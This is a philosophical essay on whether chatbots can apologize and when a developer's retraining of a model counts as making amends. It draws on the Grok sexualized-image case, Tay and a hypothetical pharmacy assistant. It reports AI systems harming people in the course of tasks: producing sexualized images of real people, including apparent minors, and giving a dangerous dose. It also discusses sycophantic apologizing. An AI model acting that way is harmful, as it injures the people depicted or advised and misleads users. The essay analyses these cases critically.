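Anyone can have a chatbot write its own apology, much as OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Around New Year 2026, a user of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the site, write one. For days, people had been asking Grok to alter photographs of strangers to show them in bikinis or less clothing, and the results were public on X. Some of the people in them looked like children. If a model could apologize for that, a developer's silence would matter less, because the victims would at least have heard from someone responsible.

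### The Grok apologies

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* prints users' requests to Grok alongside its outputs. One user asked for "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and Grok produced a letter addressed "Dear Community" that expressed deep regret for an image, made on December 28, of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok's letter included the lines "It's just pixels" and "Deal with it."

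Several news outlets reported the first letter as Grok's apology. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026), for example, quotes it without mentioning the user's request. Reuters ran a similar headline and later changed it, according to Techdirt.

xAI itself had not apologized. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) describes a search through the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk that turned up no official acknowledgment. When the Associated Press asked xAI for comment, it got the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies", as Chan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. X's safety team did post a statement, but it was about punishing users who made illegal content. The company knew how to apologize. In July 2025, after Grok had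 praised Hitler, xAI wrote that it was deeply sorry for the "horrific behavior" and had modified the system, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

On January 14, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The company had restricted image generation and editing the week before. The new rule applied to paying subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had retrained the model, and the measures may have been filters placed around it. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) cited reports that the measures weren't working yet. In November, Virginia sued the companies behind Grok. The state alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate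 app and website, and that the January statements were misleading, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). The developer, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics".

If the restriction worked, it made new pictures of the people depicted less likely, at least on X, but it couldn't retrieve those already in circulation. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that represents several minors, alleges that a man used xAI's technology to make sexual images of them and then spread the files on Discord, Telegram and Mega, which xAI doesn't control. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who is suing xAI over images of herself, told Fortune (2026) that she would never get them out of her head. On the day of the announcement, she called adding safety after harm "simply damage control"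 (Delouya, 2026, *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*).

### Smith's categorical apology

In his 2008 book *I Was Wrong*, the philosopher Nick Smith calls the weightiest kind of apology a categorical apology. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) lists its twelve elements and contrasts it with a rote apology, such as a bank's recorded apology for keeping customers on hold. Smith treats the twelve as a benchmark, so an apology that lacks several can still be worth having. The table groups the elements by subject but keeps Smith's numbering.

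| Concern | Smith's elements | What a model's output can meet |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Acknowledge the facts (1) and each of the harms (4), and identify the principles that make them wrong (5) | All three, as text, if the model has accurate information |
| The parties | Accept responsibility (2), as the party actually responsible (3), on principles both sides share (6), recognizing the victim as a moral agent (7) and reaching her (9) | It can reach the victim. For the rest, it can supply only suitable words |
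| The state of mind | Unconditional regret (8), sincere intentions (11) and fitting emotions (12) | Only the wording |
| The future | Commit to reform and redress (10) | The wording, and perhaps better conduct later, but not the commitment |

Grok's letter was a weak apology even judged only on its wording. It gave a date and described one image, although Grok had produced many. Chan reports that AI Forensics, a nonprofit, examined 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and found that 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The letter expressed sorrow for "any harm caused" without naming any harm, and it addressed X's users in general instead of the two girls or their parents. Its only mention of reform was a statement that xAI was reviewing the problem, which nobody at the company had publicly confirmed.

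The same user could have fixed most of the apology's faults with a more careful prompt, one that asked for a letter naming the harms, citing the right principles and speaking to the girls directly. That letter would have looked much more like a categorical apology, even though nothing about xAI or Grok would have changed.

### The argument against chatbot apologies

Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that falling short of Smith's ideal doesn't prove that a chatbot can't apologize at all. Their further argument that it can't is roughly as follows.

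1. Apologizing is an act that a speaker performs by speaking, and it takes a certain agency and social standing.
2. The speaker must have first-person attitudes. She has to think of the wrong as something she herself did.
3. An apology does its moral work between parties who recognize each other as moral agents, able to make commitments and to change their conduct on purpose.
4. Current chatbots do not meet these requirements.
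5. So current chatbots cannot apologize, and their most elaborate output is at best a rote apology.

The first premise comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some utterances do more than describe. When an umpire calls a player out, the player is out, but a spectator who shouts the same word changes nothing because she isn't the umpire. Apologies are less formal, but they also depend on who is speaking. A chatbot might therefore be able to state facts without being able to apologize for anything.

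To support the second premise, Magnus and colleagues consider a person who hears someone else say "I am angry." The listener concludes that the speaker is angry, not that she herself is. Chatbots output "I" because the human writing in their training data is full of it, and echoing other people's first-person sentences doesn't give anyone first-person beliefs. I find this premise the least secure, because the argument shows that copying such sentences isn't enough but leaves open whether training could produce first-person beliefs in some other way. Magnus and colleagues cite the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think the models behind advanced chatbots probably already have representations that are somewhat like beliefs.

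The third premise depends less on what happens inside the model. Someone who accepts an apology assumes that the other party is accountable and can credibly promise not to repeat the wrong. Magnus and colleagues argue that even if a chatbot happens to do better after outputting an apology, the improvement doesn't show that the apology expressed a decision to change.

### Why pretending doesn't help

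Users might not care whether the model can apologize. They could treat its output as an apology while knowing that it isn't one, much as they already treat a chatbot's output as information without deciding whether the chatbot can assert anything.

Magnus and colleagues think this works for information but fails for apologies. They borrow the philosopher Kendall Walton's distinction between pretending for its own sake and pretending that helps someone with something real. A child playing firefighter pretends that the couch is a fire truck, but a bathtub would do just as well, because the fun is in the pretending. When a friend says to find Orion's belt and look up from there, the pretense that a hunter is standing in the sky helps someone find a real star.

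Pretending that a chatbot makes statements can help a user learn about the real world, much as picturing Orion as a hunter helps people find stars. If Ana treats the assistant's output as a claim about her medicine, she can check it against the label and perhaps learn the right dose. If she treats the output as an apology, she can only imagine that the assistant, say, regrets her two nights in hospital, and she learns nothing about her medicine, the pharmacy or the developer.

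Magnus and colleagues allow an exception. If a chatbot apologized more profusely for worse mistakes, or produced no apology when it had made none, its apologies would carry information. Suppose that a chatbot's answers are wrong 10% of the time, and that when users complain about an answer, it apologizes for 95% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones. If users complain about right and wrong answers equally often, the chance that an answer was wrong, given an apology, is

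$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.105$$

The apology gives the user almost no new information, since the chance that the answer was wrong was already 10%. If training cut the rate of apologies for correct answers from 90% to 5%, the same calculation would put that chance at about 68% after an apology, which would be a good reason to check the answer again. The apology would then work like a car's warning light, which is useful without being a sign of remorse.

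### Memory and needless apologies in 2026

Support for the third premise depends partly on the technology of 2024, when Magnus and colleagues collected most of their examples. They point out that many chatbots kept nothing from a conversation once the user closed it, and that free versions often lacked memory even when better versions had it. This is less true now, because the major chatbots can store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations.

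But memory of this kind doesn't bring a chatbot much closer to apologizing. A chatbot has no way to make a commitment in one conversation govern what it does in all the others, and stored notes don't give it one. A note in Ana's account about her double dose wouldn't make the chatbot's next answer to Ben any safer. Memory also isn't what makes an apology sincere. A woman with severe amnesia may forget by evening that she apologized at noon, and still have meant it.

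The other premise that could become outdated is that chatbots apologize whenever a user complains, with or without good reason. In one example, from October 2024, the user opens a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by claiming to have lost $130 because of an earlier wrong answer. Copilot outputs an apology, "I'm really sorry to hear that," before there is any way to tell whether there was a mistake, and then asks what the topic was.

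The two Grok letters are only weak evidence for the premise in 2026, because both users asked for a piece of writing. A professional speechwriter could have written both letters without losing her ability to apologize for her own mistakes. The letters do show that the wording of an apology from Grok was no evidence of regret. To find out how readily a current model apologizes unprompted, researchers would have to give it many complaints, some of them baseless, and compare how often it apologizes for the valid and the baseless ones. Developers could train a model to do better on such a test, and they have reason to, since needless apologizing is a form of the sycophancy that OpenAI has promised to test for. This premise is therefore likely to weaken over time, while the one about accountability doesn't depend on how well a model tells valid complaints from baseless ones.

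### Reform without commitment

Smith's tenth element is a commitment to reform and redress, which the apologizer must then prove by "resisting opportunities and temptations to reoffend" for the rest of her life. Corrective training can produce much of this conduct without the commitment. If xAI had retrained Grok to refuse every request to undress a stranger in an image, including requests from users who had traded tricks for getting around its limits, Grok would have resisted thousands of opportunities to reoffend without anyone having made a commitment.

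For someone who is still at risk, a working fix could be worth more than an apology. St. Clair asked the court for a temporary restraining order to stop Grok from making images that undress her. She would presumably prefer a fix without an apology to a moving apology from a model that kept producing the images. The fix would be worth much less to someone who had already taken every photograph of herself offline, and it would not redress the harm already done to either of them. St. Clair is also seeking compensation.

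A commitment covers situations that nobody has listed. If a man promises his ex-wife never to share a private picture of her again, he understands that the promise extends to videos and to websites that don't exist yet. Training covers the kinds of prompt in its examples, plus whatever the model generalizes from them, and a filter covers what its designers specified. X's announcement was about the Grok account on X, but someone who had promised St. Clair to stop undressing her in images would have understood that the promise also applied to Grok's app and website.

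A commitment also gives the other person grounds for complaint if it is broken. St. Clair says that after she publicly refused her consent, she was promised that Grok would not alter her images again without her permission, and that the images kept coming. Business Standard's *Mother of one of Elon Musk's children sues xAI over explicit images* (2026) attributes the promise to the chatbot, while the San Mateo Daily Journal attributes it to the platform. If it came only from the chatbot, nobody had given her their word, whereas if the company made the promise, it wronged her a second time by breaking it.

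Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, considers a technical remedy in which a robot sends its developers an error report whenever it apologizes. Kureha replies that the person who hears the apology still can't tell whether anyone has corrected the fault. A human apology usually includes a commitment to put things right, and the robot's apology lacks this acceptance of responsibility for the future.

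### Readmission or recertification

After an incident, a developer may take a model out of service, retrain it and redeploy it. This looks a little like readmitting an offender, which Braithwaite wants communities to do once they have condemned the offense. When the football club's parents let their old treasurer mark out the pitch, they were making a judgment about him, having heard him confess and seen him repay the money. He also had something at stake, and could fairly have complained if they had shunned him for life after that.

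An inspector who passes a repaired elevator makes no such judgment. She tests the brakes and cables against a standard, and she does not wrong the elevator if she fails it. She uses its history only to decide what to test.

Returning a retrained model to service is closer to the inspection. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, similarly describes developers adding data and further training until a system's risk is morally acceptable and it is fit for deployment. The developer has to ask how often and how badly the model still fails, but doesn't have to ask whether it has earned its return.

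An airline may send a pilot back to the simulator after a bad landing and return her to duty once she lands well. But if she had been drunk, good landings wouldn't be enough, because the airline would also want to know how she now regarded what she had done. However serious the incident, people can ask a model only for better test results, and any further questions have to go to the people who released it.

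The elevator comparison can make AI developers look better than they are, though. Elevator inspectors often work for someone other than the building's owner, whereas an AI developer may test and approve its own repair. Elevator passengers also chose to ride, while many of the people in Grok's pictures had never used Grok. Gogoshin's proposal partly addresses this. She wants the legitimate stakeholders, including everyone significantly involved, to endorse a system before its deployment, knowing what it does and how often it errs. If that includes the people in the pictures, they would have a say in whether Grok's image editing came back. They would be judging a product and the company behind it, and wouldn't have to decide whether to forgive Grok.

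### Judging responsibility by its results

Gogoshin also asks why it matters whether a machine can be responsible. In an earlier article, *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, she drew on how people actually hold one another responsible to question the near-consensus that robots can't be. In the 2024 paper she assumes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, but argues that people lose less by this than they fear. On her account, practices such as blame and apology mainly serve to encourage responsible behavior and to get wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done. If people can achieve these results another way, they don't need the machine to be responsible.

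Blame often achieves these aims badly. Gogoshin cites research suggesting that it can weaken people's motivation to reform, and she borrows an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to punish workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so they hid small defects until these became large ones. Later it stopped blaming individuals and treated each defect as a clue to a problem in the process, and its cars became far more reliable. Gogoshin thinks AI systems fit this approach well because, unlike humans, they "can be readily reformed". She adds that human apologies often disappoint too, since nobody can demand genuine remorse and a wrongdoer may behave better only to keep a friend or a job.

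She is right that a silent fix can do more good than a sincere apology that isn't followed by change. Her word "readily" is optimistic, though, since training on a narrow task can have wide side effects. Reform is also only one of the goods she lists, and retraining a model doesn't provide two of the others, reparations and reconciliation. The Toyota example concerns people inside one organization who share the aim of building better cars. A driver whose brakes failed isn't part of that effort, and the managers' decision to stop blaming workers doesn't weaken the driver's claim against Toyota.

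The point about insincere humans is harder to answer, because if people accept a colleague's improved behavior without checking his motives, it can seem unfair to ask more of a machine. But a colleague who apologizes only to keep his job has still admitted in front of others that he owed something, and they can hold him to it later, whatever he privately thought. When Grok's output contains the same admission, they can hold nobody to it unless xAI adopts the words as its own.

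### When a machine's apology does no harm

Kureha agrees that current robots can't take responsibility, but doesn't conclude that developers should never make them apologize. The Japanese android Erica, for example, outputs "I'm sorry, I didn't hear what you said" when its speech recognition fails. Taken literally, this assigns responsibility to a robot that can't take it. But the only harm is that someone has to repeat a sentence, and the developers have done nothing that calls for an apology of their own.

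People sometimes apologize for things that aren't their fault. The ski jumper Sara Takanashi apologized after officials at the Beijing Olympics disqualified her over her suit, and many people wondered whether she needed to. Some businesses supply agents who apologize on a client's behalf. Kureha thinks it would be unfair to forbid robots from making such apologies when people tolerate them from each other, but suspects that people tolerate too many of them.

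According to Kureha, whether a robot's apology is acceptable depends on how serious the wrong was and how much listeners believe the robot is to blame. As a contrasting case, Kureha discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted hate speech after users prompted it to. Kureha thinks Microsoft was right to apologize itself, because an apology from Tay could have obscured the company's failure to test the chatbot properly.

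The case of the Grok images is similar to Tay's. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* complains that headlines beginning "Grok says" gave the impression that someone was taking responsibility, while xAI had sent journalists only its automated insult. Kureha was discussing developers who program a robot to apologize. With Grok, a member of the public asked for the apology and journalists passed it on, so people could credit the company with an admission it had never made. A model would mislead fewer people if it named its developer instead of apologizing when a user demanded an apology for something this serious.

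### What a system would need to be a party

A machine may still be able to apologize. Companies do, and Microsoft, as distinct from its employees, probably felt nothing about Tay. If a company's apology can count, Smith's elements about emotion may matter less than those about responsibility and reform. A company can apologize because it has officers entitled to speak for it and bind its future conduct. It also has money to pay for the harm, and courts can make it pay.

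An AI system might one day qualify in a similar way. First, there would have to be a definite party that did the wrong and still exists to answer for it. It is currently unclear whether this party would be a single conversation, a set of weights or everything a company has sold under the name Grok. If it is the weights, corrective training replaces the party that would have to apologize with a slightly different one. Second, the system would need enough control over its own conduct to keep a promise to one person in its dealings with everyone else. Today only the developer has that control. Third, the system would need something of its own to give in redress, or at least something to lose if it broke its word.

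These arrangements might be enough for the kind of apology a company gives, but to apologize as a friend does, the system would also have to understand the wrong as its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Kureha cites, thought that a responsible machine would need beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. He allowed that a computer like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* might have them. Such a system could refuse to apologize when it had done nothing wrong, even under pressure from a user, and its apologies would mean more as a result.

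Creating such a party too early is risky because a developer could give a system a name, a small fund and a fluent apology, then direct every complaint to it. Even a system that met all these conditions would answer only for its own part. If a nurse apologizes to a patient for giving her the wrong dose, the hospital may still owe the patient an explanation of why nobody checked the dose.

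## Whether a developer's fix can be part of making amends

A model can't acknowledge a wrong, so any amends to Ana have to come from the people behind the pharmacy's assistant. To see whether the retraining could count toward those amends, suppose the developer wronged her by releasing the model without checking the doses it gave.

### The argument against the fix

There is a short argument that retraining, however good, does not repair anything between the developer and Ana.

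1. Moral repair requires a party who can answer for the wrong to acknowledge it to the people wronged.
2. Corrective training changes only the model's dispositions, meaning how likely the model is to produce one output or another when it gets a certain prompt.
3. Changing a model's dispositions does not acknowledge anything to anyone.
4. So corrective training alone is not moral repair.

The conclusion holds however well the training works, but the argument doesn't show that training is irrelevant to moral repair. A payment alone isn't amends by Walker's definition, as the landlord's "gesture of goodwill" showed. Payments are still often a large part of amends, and training might be too.

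### Acknowledgment by someone else

Walker's own account seems to conflict with the first premise, because she thinks a community can do part of the repair when the wrongdoer refuses. *After Harm* applies this idea to algorithms. So many people and components contribute to a complex system that it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for the harm it does. *After Harm* therefore proposes "communal responsibility", which means that the community becomes responsible for moral repair when individual responsibility is unclear or insufficient.

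In Ana's case, a health regulator might investigate, publish its finding that the assistant had doubled the dose, and tell her that she was entitled to a correct answer. She would have gained something even if the developer never wrote to her. So the first premise needs a small change to allow the acknowledgment to come from the community whose standards were supposed to protect her.

Even with this change, the silent fix doesn't make amends. The regulator repairs something by acknowledging what happened to Ana, and the retraining includes no such acknowledgment. Communal responsibility also gives a company less reason to look after the people it has wronged if it expects a regulator to do so. The paper offers the idea only as a "tentative response".

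### What ordering the training expresses

A training run is a computation that adjusts weights, so the second premise is true of the run itself. But somebody at the developer had to read the pharmacy's report, decide that the answer was unacceptable and spend money on correcting it. The developer can answer for the wrong, and people sometimes acknowledge a wrong by what they do. If a man backs his car into his neighbor's fence and spends the next Saturday rebuilding it in front of her, she may take the work as an acknowledgment even if he says little.

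Rebuilding the fence works as an acknowledgment because the neighbor can watch him do it and can't think of another reason why he would. Ana can't watch a developer retrain a model. Even if she could, the developer might be doing it to keep the pharmacy's business or to avoid a lawsuit from the next customer. Similarly, American federal courts generally don't let an injured person use a defendant's later safety improvements as proof of negligence, partly because people also make things safer after pure accidents, and partly to avoid discouraging such improvements.

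Someone might instead see retraining as a way of holding the model to account. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that people have some reason to blame AI systems, because blame can serve several of its useful functions even when it targets a machine. They doubt that retribution is one of these functions, since it is hard to see how blame could harm a current system. They also describe the forward-looking function of changing the blamed party's behavior, which retraining does far more directly than any reproach could. But they distinguish whether it makes sense to blame a system from whether the system is blameworthy. Their argument could justify a certain response to the model, but it doesn't make that response a message to Ana.

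A developer can acknowledge a wrong by ordering corrective training only if the people wronged know about the training and have some reason to see it as an acknowledgment. Usually the developer has to tell them.

### Assurances of non-recurrence

If the developer does tell Ana, the retraining can support an assurance of non-recurrence, which people often want after a wrong. Such an assurance is a commitment to those wronged that the wrong will not be repeated, together with steps that make it credible.

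International human rights law has a version of it. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a set of Basic Principles on reparation for victims of gross human rights violations. They list five forms of reparation:

- restitution, which returns what the victim lost, such as liberty, a job or property
- compensation for damage that can be assessed in money
- rehabilitation, including medical and psychological care
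- satisfaction, which includes public disclosure of the truth and a public apology
- guarantees of non-repetition.

The drafters had states and atrocities in mind, not cases like Ana's two nights in hospital, but the list still helps to check what a developer has left out. Ana should be compensated for her lost wages, and she would need continuing care if the overdose had damaged her kidneys. An explanation and an apology would belong under satisfaction. Retraining could contribute only to the last item on the list.

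Even there, the fix contributes only in part. The guarantees in the Principles are mostly reforms of institutions, such as independent courts, civilian control of the armed forces and codes of conduct for officials. The training they mention is for police officers and soldiers. This makes sense, because a guarantee of non-repetition is meant to keep the wrong from happening again. The developer wronged Ana by releasing a model without checking its doses. If it corrects the answer about her medicine and then releases its next model unchecked, it has repeated the wrong, even if nobody falls ill this time. Wilburn's demand for reform therefore applies to the company.

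A developer also has to be careful about what it promises. After retraining, the assistant gives the double dose to one in every 5,000 people who ask about the medicine. Suppose that 500 people ask each month, or 6,000 a year. At the old rate of one in fifty, about 120 of them would have got the wrong dose. At the new rate, the expected number is 1.2, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{5000}\right)^{6000} \approx 0.70$$

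A promise that the error will never happen again would therefore probably prove false within a year, even after a hundredfold improvement. The developer would do better to promise things it controls, such as comparing the model's doses with an official reference before each release, having a pharmacist review a sample of answers every week, and telling affected customers within days if it finds another error. Ana could hold the developer to each of these promises, and the developer could keep them all even if the model made another mistake.

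### Five versions of Ana's case

The developer can carry out exactly the same training run, down to the last weight, in very different circumstances.

In the original case, the developer retrains the model silently. Walker writes that failing to confirm the wrong done to a victim "is itself another wrong", so the silence may add to what the developer owes. The silence may be partly innocent, since the pharmacy might have left Ana's name out of its report to protect her privacy. But the developer could have asked the pharmacy to pass on a letter to her.

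Suppose next that the developer announces the fix publicly but doesn't contact Ana. If the announcement mentions only "improved accuracy of dosing information", she learns almost nothing from it. If the company instead publishes the wrong dose, the dates and an admission that it should have checked, it confirms her story to anyone who doubted it and reaffirms the standard it broke. Still, it has addressed her only as a member of the public. Vives-Gabriel and colleagues, who study moral repair by companies, write that recognition requires the offender to identify the people it wronged and then show them, in words or gestures, that it takes notice of them. They also argue that amends affirm victims more effectively when others can see them, which is a reason to publish the admission as well as write to Ana.

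Suppose the developer writes Ana a moving apology but leaves the model as it is, so one customer in fifty still gets the double dose. When Ana hears that it has happened to somebody else, she will reasonably conclude that the company didn't mean what it wrote. For its apology to be credible, the developer has to end the danger. Retraining the model is one way to do that, but the developer could also stop it from answering questions about doses at all.

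A developer could also do everything that seems to be missing. It retrains the model and sends Ana a letter stating what the assistant told her, how the company failed to check it and what the company has changed. It pays her lost wages and gives her the name and number of an employee who will answer her questions. The developer has now made amends, and the retraining is part of them, although the model is identical to the one in the silent case. Ana may still refuse to use the assistant or never call the employee. But if the payment came with a clause denying any wrongdoing, the developer would be back in the landlord's position.

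Finally, some developers publish their models' weights, so someone else, such as a university laboratory, could retrain the model and give the corrected version to the pharmacy. The next customer would be just as safe, and Ana might be grateful, but the laboratory can't make amends for a wrong it had no part in. If the developer hired the laboratory, though, the developer can treat the work as its own response, just as a man who pays a carpenter to rebuild the neighbor's fence has still replaced it.

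### When the training counts as amends

Comparing these cases suggests four conditions. A training run is part of making amends to Ana if:

1. a party that shares responsibility for the wrong carries out the training or has someone do it on its behalf
2. that party acknowledges the wrong to her and tells her about the training as part of its response
3. the training works well enough, and the party has changed enough of its own conduct, to support an honest assurance that it will not repeat the wrong
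4. the party also addresses the harm already done to her, and gives her a real chance to question its response or ask for a different one.

Retraining the model can be part of making amends to Ana even though it protects other people. The developer owed its future customers a safer model whether or not she fell ill, and even if only Ben had received the bad reply, so the retraining can't be what it owes her in particular. It owes her an assurance, and the retraining is one of the steps that make the assurance believable. She may care about this even if she never opens the app again, because a company that leaves the danger in place seems to regard what happened to her as acceptable.

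The timing of the fix can also matter. Suppose the developer retrains the model in June for purely commercial reasons, and in September a new manager writes to Ana, admits the wrong and describes the retraining. Walker defines amends as acts intended to redress a wrong, and nobody intended the retraining that way. But the manager can still offer it as evidence that the wrong won't be repeated. Similarly, a man who stopped drinking for the sake of his liver might apologize to his sister two years later for what he did while drunk. He didn't get sober to make amends to her, but his sobriety gives her a good reason to believe him when he says he won't do it again.

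Because the conditions apply to one person at a time, the same retraining can be part of the amends to Ana and do nothing to make amends to another customer whom the developer never contacted. A developer with thousands of affected customers can't interview each of them, but it can notify them individually and give them a way to reply.

### Harm that outlasts the system

Some of those customers may still be at risk. One might have copied the double dose onto a list for her father's carers. Retraining changes the assistant's future answers, but it doesn't correct that list.

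In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) use the title phrase for effects that remain after people stop using an algorithm. They developed the idea by studying A-levels, British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries and that often decide who gets into university. In 2020 the exam boards canceled the exams because of the pandemic. Teachers had to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject, with no ties. Under the authority of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, the boards then adjusted the grades with an algorithm that also used each school's past results. They released the results on August 11, and students around the world protested. On August 17, one of the two boards operating in Bangladesh withdrew the adjusted grades and promised that no student would get a lower grade than their teacher had estimated.

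Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, starting about a year later. The revision had left all 33 students with the same grade as before or a better one. But the teachers had estimated grades while having to rank students without ties, which the boards required only because the algorithm needed it. All the teachers said they would have graded differently without the ranking. The boards never asked them to grade again, so the algorithm still influenced the supposedly human grades, an effect several participants called a ghost.

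The episode also damaged students' relationships with their teachers, whom they blamed because they couldn't reach the boards in Britain. One teacher with more than twenty years' experience had 83 missed calls in two hours on results day. After the revision, many students made amends for the unfair blame by apologizing, some with flowers. The teacher said that this "meant the world to me" but remained angry with the boards, "who used us as human shields". The boards had put both groups in this position but, according to one student, never explicitly acknowledged that they were removing the algorithm.

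These interviews show what an imprint can be like, but not how common it is. The researchers found participants through local contacts and online groups. In the second round, they introduced the idea of an imprint and asked participants to reflect on it, which probably encouraged participants to look for lasting injustice. The boards withdrew their algorithm, whereas a developer that retrains a model keeps it in use. This arguably makes the problem worse for developers, because people have even less reason to look for what the old version left behind when a corrected model is still running.

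Wong and Rieder (2025), in *When Algorithms Fail*, conclude from the Bangladeshi case that neither withdrawing a system nor reversing its decisions is enough. They adapt Walker's six tasks to algorithms. Those who have to answer for the harm may include the developer, the organization that uses the system and whoever authorized its use, so Ana could expect to hear from the pharmacy as well. They also point out that the relevant standards may be missing or inadequate when a system causes harm, in which case a community can't simply reaffirm them. If there is no rule on how thoroughly a company must test an assistant that answers medical questions, writing one is part of the repair.

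*After Harm* recommends that the exam boards clearly accept responsibility, apologize publicly to teachers as well as students, pay renewed attention to fairness in grading, and give assurances that nothing similar will happen again. It also recommends that those responsible meet the people affected. These proposals are reasonable, though the interviews don't show that they would have worked. Students who felt wronged even after getting better grades might have felt the same after an apology. The case for apologizing rests mainly on what the boards owed them, whether or not it would have helped.

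Such responses are apparently rare. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organizations abandon algorithms and what happens afterwards, found that most owners of abandoned algorithms didn't reconsider harmful past decisions or pay anyone for the harm. The revised exam grades were an exception. Some owners responded to bad publicity by changing their name. The company behind PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, became Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), which draws on theories of justice, also argues that existing responses to harm from AI don't provide meaningful redress.

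### If nobody was at fault

So far the developer has been careless. Suppose instead that it checked thousands of doses against an official reference, paid pharmacists to look for mistakes, and still missed the one that hurt Ana. If nobody did anything wrong, it isn't clear that anyone has amends to make.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, approaches such cases through the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks he owes them an answer in which he acknowledges his part in the accident, explains what happened and assures them that he took care. It may be enough to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

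Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they fully met the obligation. He supports this with the philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who has a good reason for not taking the children to the beach today still has a reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, and after the accident, the next best way to act on that reason includes answering to the family. If he refuses, his indifference disrespects them and adds what Kiener calls expressive harm.

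Kiener doesn't claim that the argument is conclusive, and some philosophers disagree with it. David Shoemaker thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's. Shoemaker could still think that a decent driver would go to see the parents. In Ana's case, the developer also has a simpler reason to answer. She can't tell from her hospital bed whether the developer was careful. If it owed her an explanation only when it was at fault, it could decide privately whether it was at fault, and she would never find out. An explanation lets her or a regulator check whether the developer was careful.

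An AI system usually has many contributors, and Kiener thinks this makes many of them responsible, although people often take it to mean that nobody is. He imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol's software speeds the car up because it wrongly classifies a brief gap in the fog as clear conditions, and the tires that Dan chose to save fuel have too little grip for the extra speed. Neither would have caused the crash alone. On Kiener's view, each of them has to answer for the whole accident, because having more contributors doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer for it, and it may be appropriate to ask that person first.

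On this view, the developer and the pharmacy both owe Ana an answer, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. In practice, each may wait for the other to write first. Kiener has also argued that people involved in building or using a system can take responsibility for a harm, much as people take on an obligation by making a promise. Doing so makes them answerable for the harm, but not blameworthy if it wasn't their fault. A bystander can't do this, because an answer from someone unconnected with the harm would mean little and might distract from those who ought to give one. The pharmacy could therefore tell Ana that it will answer for the assistant, whatever it later settles with the developer. A regulator could require companies to name someone who will answer for harms before they release a medical assistant, so that patients don't have to depend on a volunteer.

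If the developer was not at fault, it still owes Ana something less than amends, because she was harmed but not wronged. It shouldn't confess to carelessness that didn't occur, but it should tell her what happened and what it has changed. Because it retrained the model, it has something true and useful to tell her. It may also decide to pay her wages, and in this case it could honestly call the payment "goodwill".

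### If the apology is only strategy

A cynic will object that a company does all this to protect its reputation, and that a letter drafted by lawyers and publicists can't repair a moral relationship. Business ethicists have studied many apologies that deserve this suspicion. Vives-Gabriel and colleagues describe a ceremony that Prodeco, a Colombian mining company owned by Glencore, attended in 2018 in a village where armed groups had killed residents and driven others out. They cite reports that Prodeco was among the companies and institutions that had supported paramilitary groups to obtain land. The ceremony included speeches, a choir and white doves, but no one explicitly connected the company with the killings. Prodeco's president expressed solidarity and said the firm didn't have a long history in the region. Some victims felt that the event presented Prodeco as an innocent friend of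 the community.

The ceremony was defective because it did not link the company to the killings, and that gap would have remained even if the president had said the same things sincerely. So people can criticize a company's amends without knowing its managers' motives, by asking what it admitted, to whom, and what it gave up. A developer that tells Ana in writing that it never checked the dose has given her evidence she could use in court, even if it did so because it expected honesty to benefit it in the long run.

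Vives-Gabriel and colleagues argue that amends should be voluntary, comprehensive and public. A court-ordered payment can look like a cost of doing business, especially if the company earned more than that from the harmful practice. People may also dismiss a payment without an apology as a bribe and an apology without a payment as empty, and the researchers cite some evidence that companies do better when they combine the two. The requirement that amends be voluntary is harder to apply. If a regulator orders a developer to retrain its model and notify its customers, Ana can learn little from the developer's compliance about how it regards her. But the order still leaves her better off, and the developer can do more than the order requires.

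Philosophers also disagree about whether a company can have a moral relationship with anyone. They commonly require a moral agent to have autonomy, the ability to make moral judgments, and self-control. Some think that large firms meet these conditions because they have procedures and a culture that no single employee controls. Others think that responsibility always falls on individual members. The disagreement affects who should sign the letter to Ana more than whether somebody should send one. On either view, people at the developer can find out what happened, admit it and change how the company tests its models.

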